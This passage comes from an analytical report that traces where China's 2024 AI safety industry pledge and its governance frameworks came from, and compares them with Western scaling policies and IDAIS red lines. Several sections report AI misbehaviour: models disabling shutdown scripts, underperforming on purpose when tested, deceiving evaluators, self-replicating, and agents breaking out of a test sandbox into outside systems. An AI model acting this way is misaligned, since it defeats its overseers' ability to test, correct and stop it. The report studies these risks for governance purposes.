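| December 2024 | **2024 Commitments** | | | |
| February 2025 | National Emergency Response Plan | Monitoring and prevention of AI security incidents | No, it directs public authorities | The 2025 revision only |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | Technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response | No, it directs officials | The 2025 revision only |
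| July 2025 | **Revised pledge; Shanghai framework** | | | |
| 15 September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | More detailed countermeasures and a method for grading risks | No | Neither |
| October 2025 | Cybersecurity Law amendment | AI risk monitoring, assessment and oversight | Yes, as law | Neither |
| May 2026 | Policy on AI agents | Controls on improper behaviour by agents | Unclear: guidelines, but worded as requirements | Neither |
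| 14 September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Updated countermeasures, with an appendix on agents | No | Neither |

Of these directives, only the Plenum decision and Framework 1.0 could have influenced the 2024 Commitments. The national emergency plan listed "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases two months after companies had promised to keep an emergency procedure ready, so that promise can't have come from the plan. It could have come from the older Cybersecurity Law.

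The April 2025 session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, may have influenced the documents of July 2025. At the session, Xi Jinping called for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. Chinese disaster management uses the same language. According to Zhang and colleagues, the country's Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention, monitoring and early warning, rescue, and recovery, and a unified national framework has existed since the early 2000s. The leadership was fitting AI into a system built for floods and epidemics. This looks like localisation if the worry about AI catastrophes came from abroad, but Chinese officials could have extended the system to a new hazard without foreign prompting.

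The Shanghai framework, published three months later, includes early-warning signs. Zhang and colleagues show that plans of this type fit the prevention and monitoring phases of the emergency system, but they present the connection as a proposal to regulators, not as a finding about what the Shanghai drafters intended.

China issues so many directives that finding one shortly before a pledge is weak evidence of influence. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the longest gap between two directives in the table is about seven months, so any pledge released in that period would have followed a directive by about seven months at most. The 2024 Commitments also came about seven months after the Seoul summit.

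### Framework 1.0 as a source for the pledge

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) is a more plausible source for the pledge than the Plenum decision, because some of its measures resemble specific promises in the pledge. It covers the risk that attackers will poison training data by tampering with it or inserting errors, which is closer to the pledge's clause on data poisoning than TC260-003's limits on unlawful content are. Its measures for developers also include tracking vulnerabilities in software and hardware, and disclosing what their products can do, where they can be used and what risks they carry.

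The Framework also lists industry self-regulation, alongside government oversight and public scrutiny, as a way of governing AI. That would have given the alliance official support for a pledge, but the Cybersecurity Law had provided such support since 2017.

TC260's Framework 1.0 proposes registering AI systems once their computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold", which it doesn't specify. Systems that reach it would have to be registered and protected throughout their life cycle, but not halted. The Seoul summit is therefore not the only possible source for the idea of setting a threshold in advance. However, Framework 1.0 came out less than four months after the summit, so its threshold could have come from there too.

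The resemblance is weaker on the more distinctive points. Framework 1.0 warns about AI that helps people build weapons or tries to seize control from humans, while the pledge mentions neither. The Framework's technical measures don't include red-teaming, which is prominent in the pledge. The two documents overlap mostly on ordinary computer security, which Chinese law already covered. The Framework makes it more likely that the clause on data poisoning had a domestic source, but it adds little evidence that the other clauses did.

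The companies promised suitable measures for open-source releases nine months before Framework 2.0 appeared. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes that framework as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models. The only related warning in Framework 1.0 was that flaws in a foundation model could pass to other models built on it.

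The December 2024 pledge was also early on agents and robots. Its signatories promised to research the risks of both, though neither has its own entry in Framework 1.0's risk list. Framework 3.0 gave each a separate section 21 months after the pledge. This order fits Singer's view that the alliance's work foreshadows regulation, but it doesn't show that regulators took the topics from the pledge. The signatories and regulators could both have been reacting to the spread of agents and open models.

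### How the three editions changed

The Framework is guidance, but it has some practical force. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview about the third edition, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. The South Korean news site OhmyNews reports that the CAC uses the Framework's risk categories in safety assessments and refers to the Framework when companies file their AI services. If so, ignoring it could make it harder to launch a chatbot.

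The first edition lists AI escaping human control last among the ethical risks, after discrimination and the disruption of social order. It describes AI that might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control. The technical measures for ethical risks are filtering out discrimination and having emergency controls for AI in key sectors, neither of which is designed for a system that resists its operators.

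TC260-003 raised similar risks in February 2024, so The Straits Times is too late in dating China's first explicit official scenario of this kind to Framework 1.0. TC260-003 came before the Seoul summit but after the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which could therefore have influenced it.

Framework 2.0 added a possible trigger, a sudden leap in AI's intelligence. It also made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance, and a new appendix put human control first among its criteria for trustworthy AI. Sheehan and Singer quote the proposed remedies, which include "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology whom they cite, credits this edition with bringing existential risks into policy. The first edition had already named those risks, and the second added proposals for dealing with them.

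TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes unexpected behaviour among the risks inherent in models. A model might obtain permissions without authorisation, evade safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. A separate box describes actual cases in which models disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, or performed worse on purpose when they noticed they were being tested. The preface adds that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that its development could outpace people's ability to predict and control it.

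The list of risks that call for timely measures also grew. In 2024 it covered threats to national security, the public interest, and people's rights and interests. In 2026 it also included threats to human survival and development (人类生存发展).

The guidance on weapons changed less between the first two editions. The first edition already warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, obtain and use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It recommended keeping sensitive data on these weapons out of training sets and tracing who uses an AI system and for what purpose. The second edition added that terrorists might obtain knowledge of these weapons through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. It kept the recommendation on training data almost word for word.

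The third edition expands its coverage of cyberattacks, which the first edition treated mainly as something people do with AI's help. Its section on AI's impact on cybersecurity warns that an agent pursuing a legitimate goal might decide to attack a system and carry out the attack itself.

The third edition also lists four categories of agent risk: misuse of identity or permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. An appendix covers how to manage them. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, developers should give each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, require human approval for risky operations, and withdraw the agent's credentials when they retire it. The article compares this to managing an employee from hiring to departure.

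### Foreign material in a Chinese framework

The prefaces to the first and third editions of the AI Safety Governance Framework credit no foreign document. The CAC's announcement of the second edition, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, presents the first as a step in carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative. Sheehan and Singer report that the second edition's acknowledgements name Chinese technical institutes, laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei.

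However, foreign models were available. Haynes Boone's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, 20 months before Framework 1.0. Both are voluntary guidance. Chinese standards bodies could have borrowed from the NIST framework, but they didn't need an American example to write non-binding guidance.

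China Daily quotes one Chinese expert as saying that Framework 2.0 aligned China further with international norms and responded to "consensus concepts such as trustworthy AI and AI for good". He may have been promoting the document to readers abroad, so his statement is better evidence of how China wanted others to see the Framework than of how TC260 wrote it.

The best evidence of foreign material is in the third edition's box on misbehaving models. In one example, a model broke out of a test environment and entered real external systems to raise its score. TC260 attributes the examples to unnamed "industry reports" (业界相关报道), but this one closely resembles a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 1 September, two weeks before the Framework came out, a senior CAC official warned about frontier models that bypass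 sandboxes and attack real systems, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*.

If TC260 meant the Hugging Face incident, an official Chinese text referred to a foreign event within about two months, without naming a source. CAICT had seven months between Seoul and its own pledge. The lack of foreign citations in a Chinese directive is therefore weak evidence that its content originated in China. A precedent in Framework 1.0 is also weak evidence that a clause in the pledge originated in China, since the Framework may itself have taken the idea from abroad.

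Other parts of the Framework have an obvious domestic purpose. Both the first and third editions treat foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software as a safety risk inherent in AI. The first also warns about "cognitive warfare", including propaganda that threatens a country's sovereignty. Neither is likely to have come from an American framework.

The origin of the term "loss of control" (失控) is harder to trace. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from a university centre for security studies, found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese literature. TC260 might have adopted a foreign concept before Chinese scholars had defined it. But 失控 is also an everyday word for anything that gets out of hand, so officials may not have thought it needed a definition.

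### The agent rules and the planned law

The CAC, the national economic planning agency and MIIT issued the policy on agents in May 2026. It tells developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and says users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. The Straits Times calls the text "guidelines" but also says it "requires" these measures. Neither the Straits Times nor Outlook India mentions a penalty.

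A mandatory national standard on agent safety would be clearer. China has begun to draft one, and Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the world's first. A general AI law is further off. At a United Nations meeting in August 2026, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI said only that China was speeding up research into broader legislation.

MIIT has also moved closer to the CAC's area of responsibility. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that one of the ministry's research centres began recruiting partners in July 2026 for a benchmark that includes content safety. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the CAC's rules for chatbots. This makes it harder to attribute the lack of a content clause in the 2024 Commitments to a lasting division of labour between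 the two bureaucracies, although the division may have been sharper in 2024.

None of these texts can explain what companies signed in 2024 or 2025, and they did not make the pledges redundant. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a CAC official says that China still urgently needs regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to check the strength of models' safeguards. Companies had promised to deal with data poisoning almost two years earlier.

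### Where the slogans came from

The pledge also contains phrases with a clear official history, including one that links "high-level security" to "high-quality development". A Chinese guide to AI standards includes an instruction to officials to "coordinate high-quality development and high-level security". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the guide no later than July 2024, at least five months before the pledge. The guide concerns industrial standards, which CAICT's parent ministry handles, so CAICT's staff would have known the phrase well.

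"People-centred" and "AI for good" appear together in the opening paragraph of Framework 1.0, whose stated purpose is to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative. All three slogans were therefore in official use before December 2024, and CAICT did not need to take them from a foreign pledge.

The phrases about people and "good" are very weak evidence of where the pledges came from. TC260 kept them almost unchanged in the third edition of its framework, while it rewrote the passages on loss of control and agents. The day after that edition appeared, a foreign ministry spokesman used similar words in answering American researchers' warnings about AI, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Phrases that suit a technical framework, a diplomatic statement and an industry pledge could accompany almost any content, whether or not it was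 borrowed.

A new slogan can show how quickly a document picks up the leadership's language. The preface to Framework 3.0 says that TC260 is looking for answers to four "questions of the times" about AI. These are probably the four questions that open Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), an article about Xi's speech at a Shanghai AI conference in July 2026. The questions are how people should live with thinking machines, keep algorithmic decisions secure, make governance keep pace and include those being left behind. Framework 3.0 also contains the examples of misbehaving models, at least one of which probably came from an American company's systems. Its slogans and its technical content have different sources, and the same could be true of the pledge.

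The slogans may not be purely Chinese either. If "AI for good" is an international consensus concept, as the expert in China Daily says, then an official Chinese text of 2023 or 2024 that uses it is a possible source for CAICT but not necessarily the concept's origin.

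## The Chinese frontier risk frameworks compared with responsible scaling policies

Shanghai AI Laboratory has been more open about its foreign sources than CAICT or TC260. In December 2024 its researchers proposed a "Yellow Line", an early warning that an AI model is becoming dangerous, and wrote that it was meant to "complement and extend" frameworks such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policies. Seven months later the laboratory and Concordia AI built their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework around red and yellow lines. The yellow line therefore has a documented Western source, but much of the rest of the framework comes from general risk management. A later companion framework covers the risks of openly released models, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly avoid by keeping their best models closed.

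### How a scaling policy works

The testing organisation METR introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and the first company policy followed that September. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework among the original policies.

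Besides thresholds and conditions for halting, the common elements that METR (2025) lists include measures to stop outsiders from stealing a model's weights and users from misusing its dangerous capabilities.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) turns thresholds and safeguards into pairs of measurements. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous a model is, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches a set value, the control indicator must reach its own set value, or the company pauses. In a hypothetical example, a company decides that once a model can solve half the problems in a test of hazardous biology, its filters must stop 99.9% of a red team's attacks. If the model solves 55% and the filters stop only 98%, the company must pause.

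### The 45-degree line

In *Towards AI-45° Law* (December 2024), Yang, Lu and colleagues plot a model's safety against its capability. Their "law" is a recommendation that the two rise at the same rate, along a 45-degree line where safety equals capability. They allow some deviation but think AI has fallen far below the line. The red lines lie in the lower right of the graph, where capability is high and safety is low.

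The graph suggests that a very capable model can stay out of danger if it is equally safe. Western policies usually set the threshold by capability alone and require safety measures in response. But when Yang and colleagues explain the yellow line in words, they follow the Western design, in which models below a certain capability need only basic tests and models above it need more rigorous ones. The angle also has little practical meaning unless someone can measure capability and safety in comparable units, and Yang and colleagues propose none when they set out the law.

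The red lines are credited to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists. The five red lines are autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks, and deception. Chinese scientists had therefore already helped develop the red lines, while the yellow line extends an American company's policy.

The paper is dated 24 December 2024, the same date Concordia AI gives for the alliance's pledge, so two state-backed institutions were considering thresholds at the same time. CAICT knew the term and left it out of the pledge, while the Shanghai researchers adopted the idea and cited Anthropic. The citation is weak evidence of how their attitudes to foreign ideas differed, because research papers are expected to cite sources and pledges are not. But Chinese institutions could evidently propose thresholds in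 public, so the lack of them in the pledge probably had more to do with what seventeen companies would sign.

### Six stages and three zones

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai wrote as a companion to version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, describe a process with six stages:

1. Risk identification: the developer lists what could go wrong.
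2. Risk thresholds: it sets red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines for the warning signs that precede them.
3. Risk analysis: it tests whether a model has crossed a yellow line, both during development and after release.
4. Risk evaluation: it places the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. Risk mitigation: it applies the safeguards that the zone requires.
6. Risk governance: it decides who is responsible and who checks their work.

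AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* divides risks into four kinds. Misuse comes from malicious people, and loss of control comes from a model's tendency to undermine human control. Accidents result from human error or a model's misjudgment. Systemic risks arise when institutions can't cope with how widely people use AI.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory's first evaluation report, describes how developers should respond to each zone. They can deploy a green-zone model routinely if they keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, developers suspend development, deployment or both until they have reduced the risk enough.

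The red zone restores what CAICT left out of the 2024 Commitments. The evaluation report describes red lines as "intolerable thresholds", and the Seoul signatories had agreed to identify thresholds for intolerable risk. The shared use of "intolerable" adds to the case for a Western source, though industrial safety specialists also use the word to describe risks.

The order of the stages is poor evidence that the Shanghai framework borrowed from any one text. Five months earlier, Campos and colleagues at the French organisation SaferAI had published a framework with nearly the same title, whose stages are risk identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. But CAICT had proposed a sequence of governance, identification, assessment and response in December 2024, and a sample policy that METR (2025) based mainly on the EU's code of practice also starts with identification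 and analysis. All of these sequences resemble the standard one in ISO's guidance on risk management. The similar title is only slightly stronger evidence, since NIST had already published an "AI Risk Management Framework" in 2023.

The Shanghai framework classifies risks more like Western company policies than like China's official guidance. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes TC260's Framework 3.0 as sorting risks by whether they are inherent in the technology, arise from its application or follow from its wider effects. Some Western developers classify risks using model capabilities, safety assessments and thresholds, and the Shanghai evaluators work in roughly the same way.

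### Biological misuse, from threshold to response

A developer using the Shanghai framework would first set a red line for biological misuse, such as a model enabling a mass-casualty attack. The developer can't wait for an attack to find out whether a model crosses that line, so it looks for scenarios that could contribute to one. It considers the deployment environment, the threat source and the model's enabling capability together.

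Suppose anyone can use a chatbot anonymously, a malicious group has some laboratory training, and the chatbot is good at explaining why an experiment failed. Together, these conditions could cross a yellow line. If only vetted scientists could use the chatbot, the same capability would be less worrying.

The next step is to test the capability. In July 2025 the laboratory's evaluators asked models to find errors in biological laboratory protocols, because such help could lower technical barriers for an attacker. They also tested the models' hazardous biological knowledge and recorded how readily the models refused to share it. They concluded that they could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and that firmer claims would require more detailed threat modelling.

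A developer that accepted that result would strengthen its safeguards and control access. According to Tse and colleagues, version 2.0 of the framework offers three ways to do this: checking who the users are, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where customers deploy it.

Anthropic had faced a similar uncertainty in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed the company's third level of safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. The Shanghai evaluators reasoned similarly, but they were testing other companies' models and could not apply safeguards to them.

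The table compares the Shanghai framework with the 2025 versions of three Western policies. The dates of the Western versions come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Google DeepMind's version came out in September, two months after the Shanghai framework, but the company had used critical capability levels since 2024.

| Framework | What it grades | Biological threshold | Response | Condition for stopping |
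|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai framework, July 2025 | Models, by zone, in each risk area | Yellow line: a threat scenario that could lead to an unacceptable outcome | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Red zone: suspend development, deployment or both |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | Safeguards, by AI Safety Level | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use such a weapon | Level 3 protection against theft and misuse | The company can't put the required safeguards in place |
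| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Capabilities, as High or Critical | High: meaningful help for novices to create a known threat. Critical: help for experts to create a highly dangerous new one, or a model that can do the whole job itself | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Critical: halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
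| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | Capabilities, by critical capability level | Enough help for actors with limited resources to cause severe additional harm | Stronger security and a reviewed case that release is safe | The company doesn't judge that case adequate |

OpenAI's framework is the closest to Shanghai's because both have a lower level that requires safeguards and a higher one that can stop development. The Western thresholds are more specific about whom a model would help and with what. The Shanghai framework's main addition is to include the deployment environment in the threshold, whereas the Western companies mostly define a capability first and consider access when they choose safeguards.

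The frameworks also differ on persuasion. OpenAI stopped tracking it under its framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind didn't add harmful manipulation to its own until that September. The Shanghai laboratory tested models for both in July, so it wasn't following either company's latest policy. It could still have got the idea from OpenAI's 2023 framework, which tracked persuasion.

### The Western templates have moved

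Any comparison has to specify which version of a framework it uses. CAICT describes OpenAI's framework as having four risk levels and allowing deployment only at medium or below, which matches the 2023 edition. The 2025 edition keeps only the High and Critical levels, and OpenAI can release a High model if it considers the safeguards sufficient.

Anthropic made a larger change with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 with a new structure of safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

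Version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework came out five months later. Tse and colleagues take their red and yellow lines from it, and describe a red zone that calls for "development and deployment restrictions". If the Shanghai drafters had only been following Anthropic, they would have had reason to weaken this part. On paper, the Chinese framework is now stricter about stopping than the policy that inspired its yellow lines. Its drafters could also keep it strict more easily, because they weren't promising to halt a commercial product of their own.

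The Western policies weren't very strict. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as a pause, and some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear explanation.

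Most of the frameworks also did not mention a dedicated executive for risk. Only Anthropic described such a position in detail, and the median score on this criterion was zero. The first promise in China's 2024 Commitments was to name a leader for AI safety, which few Western companies had written into their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored only what the documents contain, so a company could have had such an executive without mentioning it.

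Some of these policies now have legal consequences. Developers can use them to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and a California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Researchers have also tried to bring the policies closer to older forms of risk management. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares them with international standards and looks for ways each could strengthen the other. The Shanghai framework also combines these policies with older risk management, so its resemblance to them partly reflects a wider trend.

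### The July 2025 evaluation

The laboratory tested 18 models that were available by 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese, two from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba, and all eight had open weights. The other ten were Western models from Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and five of these ten models were closed. The laboratory didn't test any of the models it develops itself, the Intern series.

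| Risk area | What the evaluators tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers in security contests; developing an attack unaided | All green |
| Biological and chemical risks | Hazardous knowledge, refusals and laboratory troubleshooting | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most yellow |
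| Strategic deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; underperforming on purpose in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Secretly pursuing a different goal during AI development | All green |
| Self-replication | Copying itself and its software to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several AI agents working together on fraud | No zone assigned |

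The evaluators regard collusion as a systemic risk, which depends on more than what one model can do, so they didn't give it a zone. They tested nothing in the accident category. No model reached a red zone, but newer models tended to have lower safety scores on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

The areas chosen go beyond biological weapons and cyberattacks, which Stelling and colleagues say Western frameworks tend to focus on, but the subjects were not new. The report's first paragraph cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR on frontier risks, and the laboratory used Inspect, software from the UK's AI Safety Institute, for part of its capability testing. Elmgren and colleagues describe the evaluations as building on "global best practices", which seems fair.

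The results cover mid-2025 models and are weak evidence about current ones. In February 2026 the laboratory issued an updated report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which AI45Lab describes as covering newer models and benchmarks. In August 2026 Concordia AI announced that risk indices on its separate monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold".

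### When a developer can't take a model back

Version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework appeared in July 2026. In November, Concordia AI and Z.ai (which signed the Seoul Commitments as Zhipu AI) published its companion on open weights. Tse and colleagues observe that many of the general framework's safeguards assume that the developer still controls the model and can block a user, filter an answer or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can't do any of these things to other people's copies.

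They go through the six stages and change whatever depends on that control. For thresholds they use four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment.** Anyone can run the model in a hospital, a bank or a private project, under any country's laws.
- **Threat source.** The developer can't exclude any group of users. A skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result, which people with no such skills can then download.
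- **Enabling capability.** Evaluators should judge the model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after further training.
- **Societal resilience.** A society can absorb more risk if, for example, companies that make DNA screen their orders and cybersecurity is strong.

The July 2025 evaluation had used the first three dimensions. In the open-weight version, a model crosses a threshold when those three together exceed what resilience can absorb.

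Two hypothetical companies use identical weights and set the same limit of 60 points on a test of dangerous knowledge. One offers the model only through its website, where refusals and filters keep the score at 20. The other publishes the weights. Its model also scores 20 as released, but after an attacker removes the refusals it scores 65, which is over the limit. This is why Tse and colleagues say an open model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower as-released capability than a closed one.

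The resilience dimension is harder to apply. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgment but give no scale, so two honest developers could reach opposite conclusions. They also refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but a model that anyone can download has no single one. A developer in a well-defended country could approve a release that is dangerous elsewhere. It would be safer to take the least prepared society as the standard, but then very few powerful models might pass.

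The zones also trigger different measures for open weights:

| Zone | Shanghai framework, July 2025 | Open-weight framework, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Full release of the weights, with documentation and monitoring through available feedback channels |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Staged or restricted release, or access through the developer's servers while it evaluates the weights |
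| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both | Suspend or postpone release; if the weights are already public, rely on measures by others, such as hosting platforms |

Tse and colleagues cite Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, because vetted security partners tested it before the company published the weights. For more lasting protection, they favour removing hazardous material from the training data, since users can't reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. They acknowledge that users can still supply the missing information while using the model.

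The framework also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them gets the most intensive evaluation and outside audits, while one well below needs only lighter checks. The argument is that a release adds little risk if people can already get the same capability elsewhere. But Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure risk relative to competitors, they can all weaken their standards together. Anthropic's new condition for pausing has the same weakness.

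### What the bibliographies reveal

The origins of the open-weight framework's 81 references look quite different from what one would expect in a copy of a Western scaling policy.

| Source | References |
|---|---|
| Western companies' scaling policies | 1 |
| ISO and IEC standards | 1 |
| TC260 | 1 |
| United Nations documents and other international reports or declarations | 8 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI and Z.ai | 7 |
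| Other Chinese institutions, companies and experts | 7 |
| Everything else, mostly research papers | 56 |

The only scaling policy Tse and colleagues cite is Meta's, and they use it only to show that developers admit they can't yet monitor open models well. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* fifteen times and a post on open weights by the UK's AI Security Institute eight times. They cite TC260 twice for its advice on how developers and open-source communities should share responsibility, but in one of those places they name its Framework 2.0 and reference Framework 3.0. They also cite the ISO standard twice, both times as a general reminder about human and organisational factors.

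By this count, open-weight specialists, many of them Western, supplied much of the technical material. Scaling policies supplied very little directly but had more influence indirectly. Tse and colleagues take the yellow lines from version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework and cite it as their source. The first version's evaluators cite the 45-degree paper, and only that paper credits Anthropic for the idea. Someone who checked only the 2026 bibliography would think the yellow line was a Chinese invention. The institute traces its own work to older CAICT papers, which could have foreign sources that are obscured in the same way.

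### The parts with no obvious Western model

The most original work is probably the stage-by-stage revision for open weights, though its components are mostly familiar. Western researchers had already proposed staged release, filtered training data and tests of deliberately altered models. Tse and colleagues cite them, along with a paper on societal adaptation to AI from a centre based in Britain. By June, Anthropic (2026) was urging governments to invest in societal resilience. Using resilience to set a release threshold seems new, as does the systematic search for every safeguard that fails once a developer gives up control.

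Chinese developers had a practical reason to do this work first, since all eight Chinese models in the 2025 evaluation were open. This suggests that they were responding independently to a local problem, even if most of the tools came from abroad.

The Chinese organisation Concordia AI had already published a report on the responsible open-sourcing of foundation models in April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit. The report may be a source for the 2024 Commitments' clause on open-source releases, which is otherwise unexplained, but the shared subject is the only evidence for a link.

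The originality has limits. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet defined thresholds specific to open-weight models, but their own four dimensions don't include a number or test that would settle a particular case. They also omit loss of control and systemic risks from their list because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes these worse than closed release does.

None of these documents binds the companies that signed the 2024 Commitments. The Shanghai framework is a proposal from a state-backed laboratory and a social enterprise. Z.ai, one of the signatories, co-authored the open-weight framework, which is offered for developers to build on but contains no promise by Z.ai to apply it. Another Chinese proposal, a World Internet Conference report covered in *AI Safety in China #24*, suggests a UN-centred framework for frontier risks. METR's list of companies with published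 scaling policies reached twelve, including firms from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but no Chinese developers.

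## The people who carried ideas between Chinese and Western institutions

In September 2024 two scientists from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Yang Chao and Lu Chaochao, signed a statement in Venice alongside a researcher from Anthropic. The statement proposed early-warning thresholds for AI models and named responsible scaling policies as something to build on. Three months later, Yang and Lu were the first two names on the paper that proposed the yellow line. CAICT, which drafted the 2024 Commitments, also worked with people who knew Western practice well, but nobody has shown that any of them contributed to the Commitments.

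### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The Venice meeting was one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where scientists and policy experts from China, the West and Singapore discuss the most extreme risks of AI and sign a joint statement. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the first dialogue with the Western researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) reports that FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, organised that meeting with a Berkeley research centre and a British foundation. According to IDAIS, the Safe AI Forum, which now supports the series, takes no money from companies' AI laboratories.

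The names and dates in the table come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and, for London, from Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

| Meeting | Chinese signatories include | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi | Coordinated global action against unacceptable risks |
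| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan, Fu Ying; Zhipu AI's chief executive; ByteDance's head of research | Five red lines; registration of powerful models |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Yao, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan, Fu Ying; Zhipu AI's chief scientist; Yang Chao and Lu Chaochao | Early-warning thresholds; emergency preparedness |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Brian Tse, Lu Chaochao; Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT | Red lines that outsiders can verify; stricter testing, because some models already deceive their makers |
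| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Joint work against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Beijing meeting produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under its five red lines, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or act to increase its own power unduly. No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out by itself a cyberattack that causes serious financial loss. Nor should any system consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines. The scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives the next day. IDAIS reports that the officials were enthusiastic, but as an organiser it was likely to describe the response favourably.

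In Venice the scientists considered how governments might enforce such limits. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for each state to set up an authority that can detect AI incidents and respond to them. These authorities would agree on model registration, incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans. Before deploying a model above a set threshold, a developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe.

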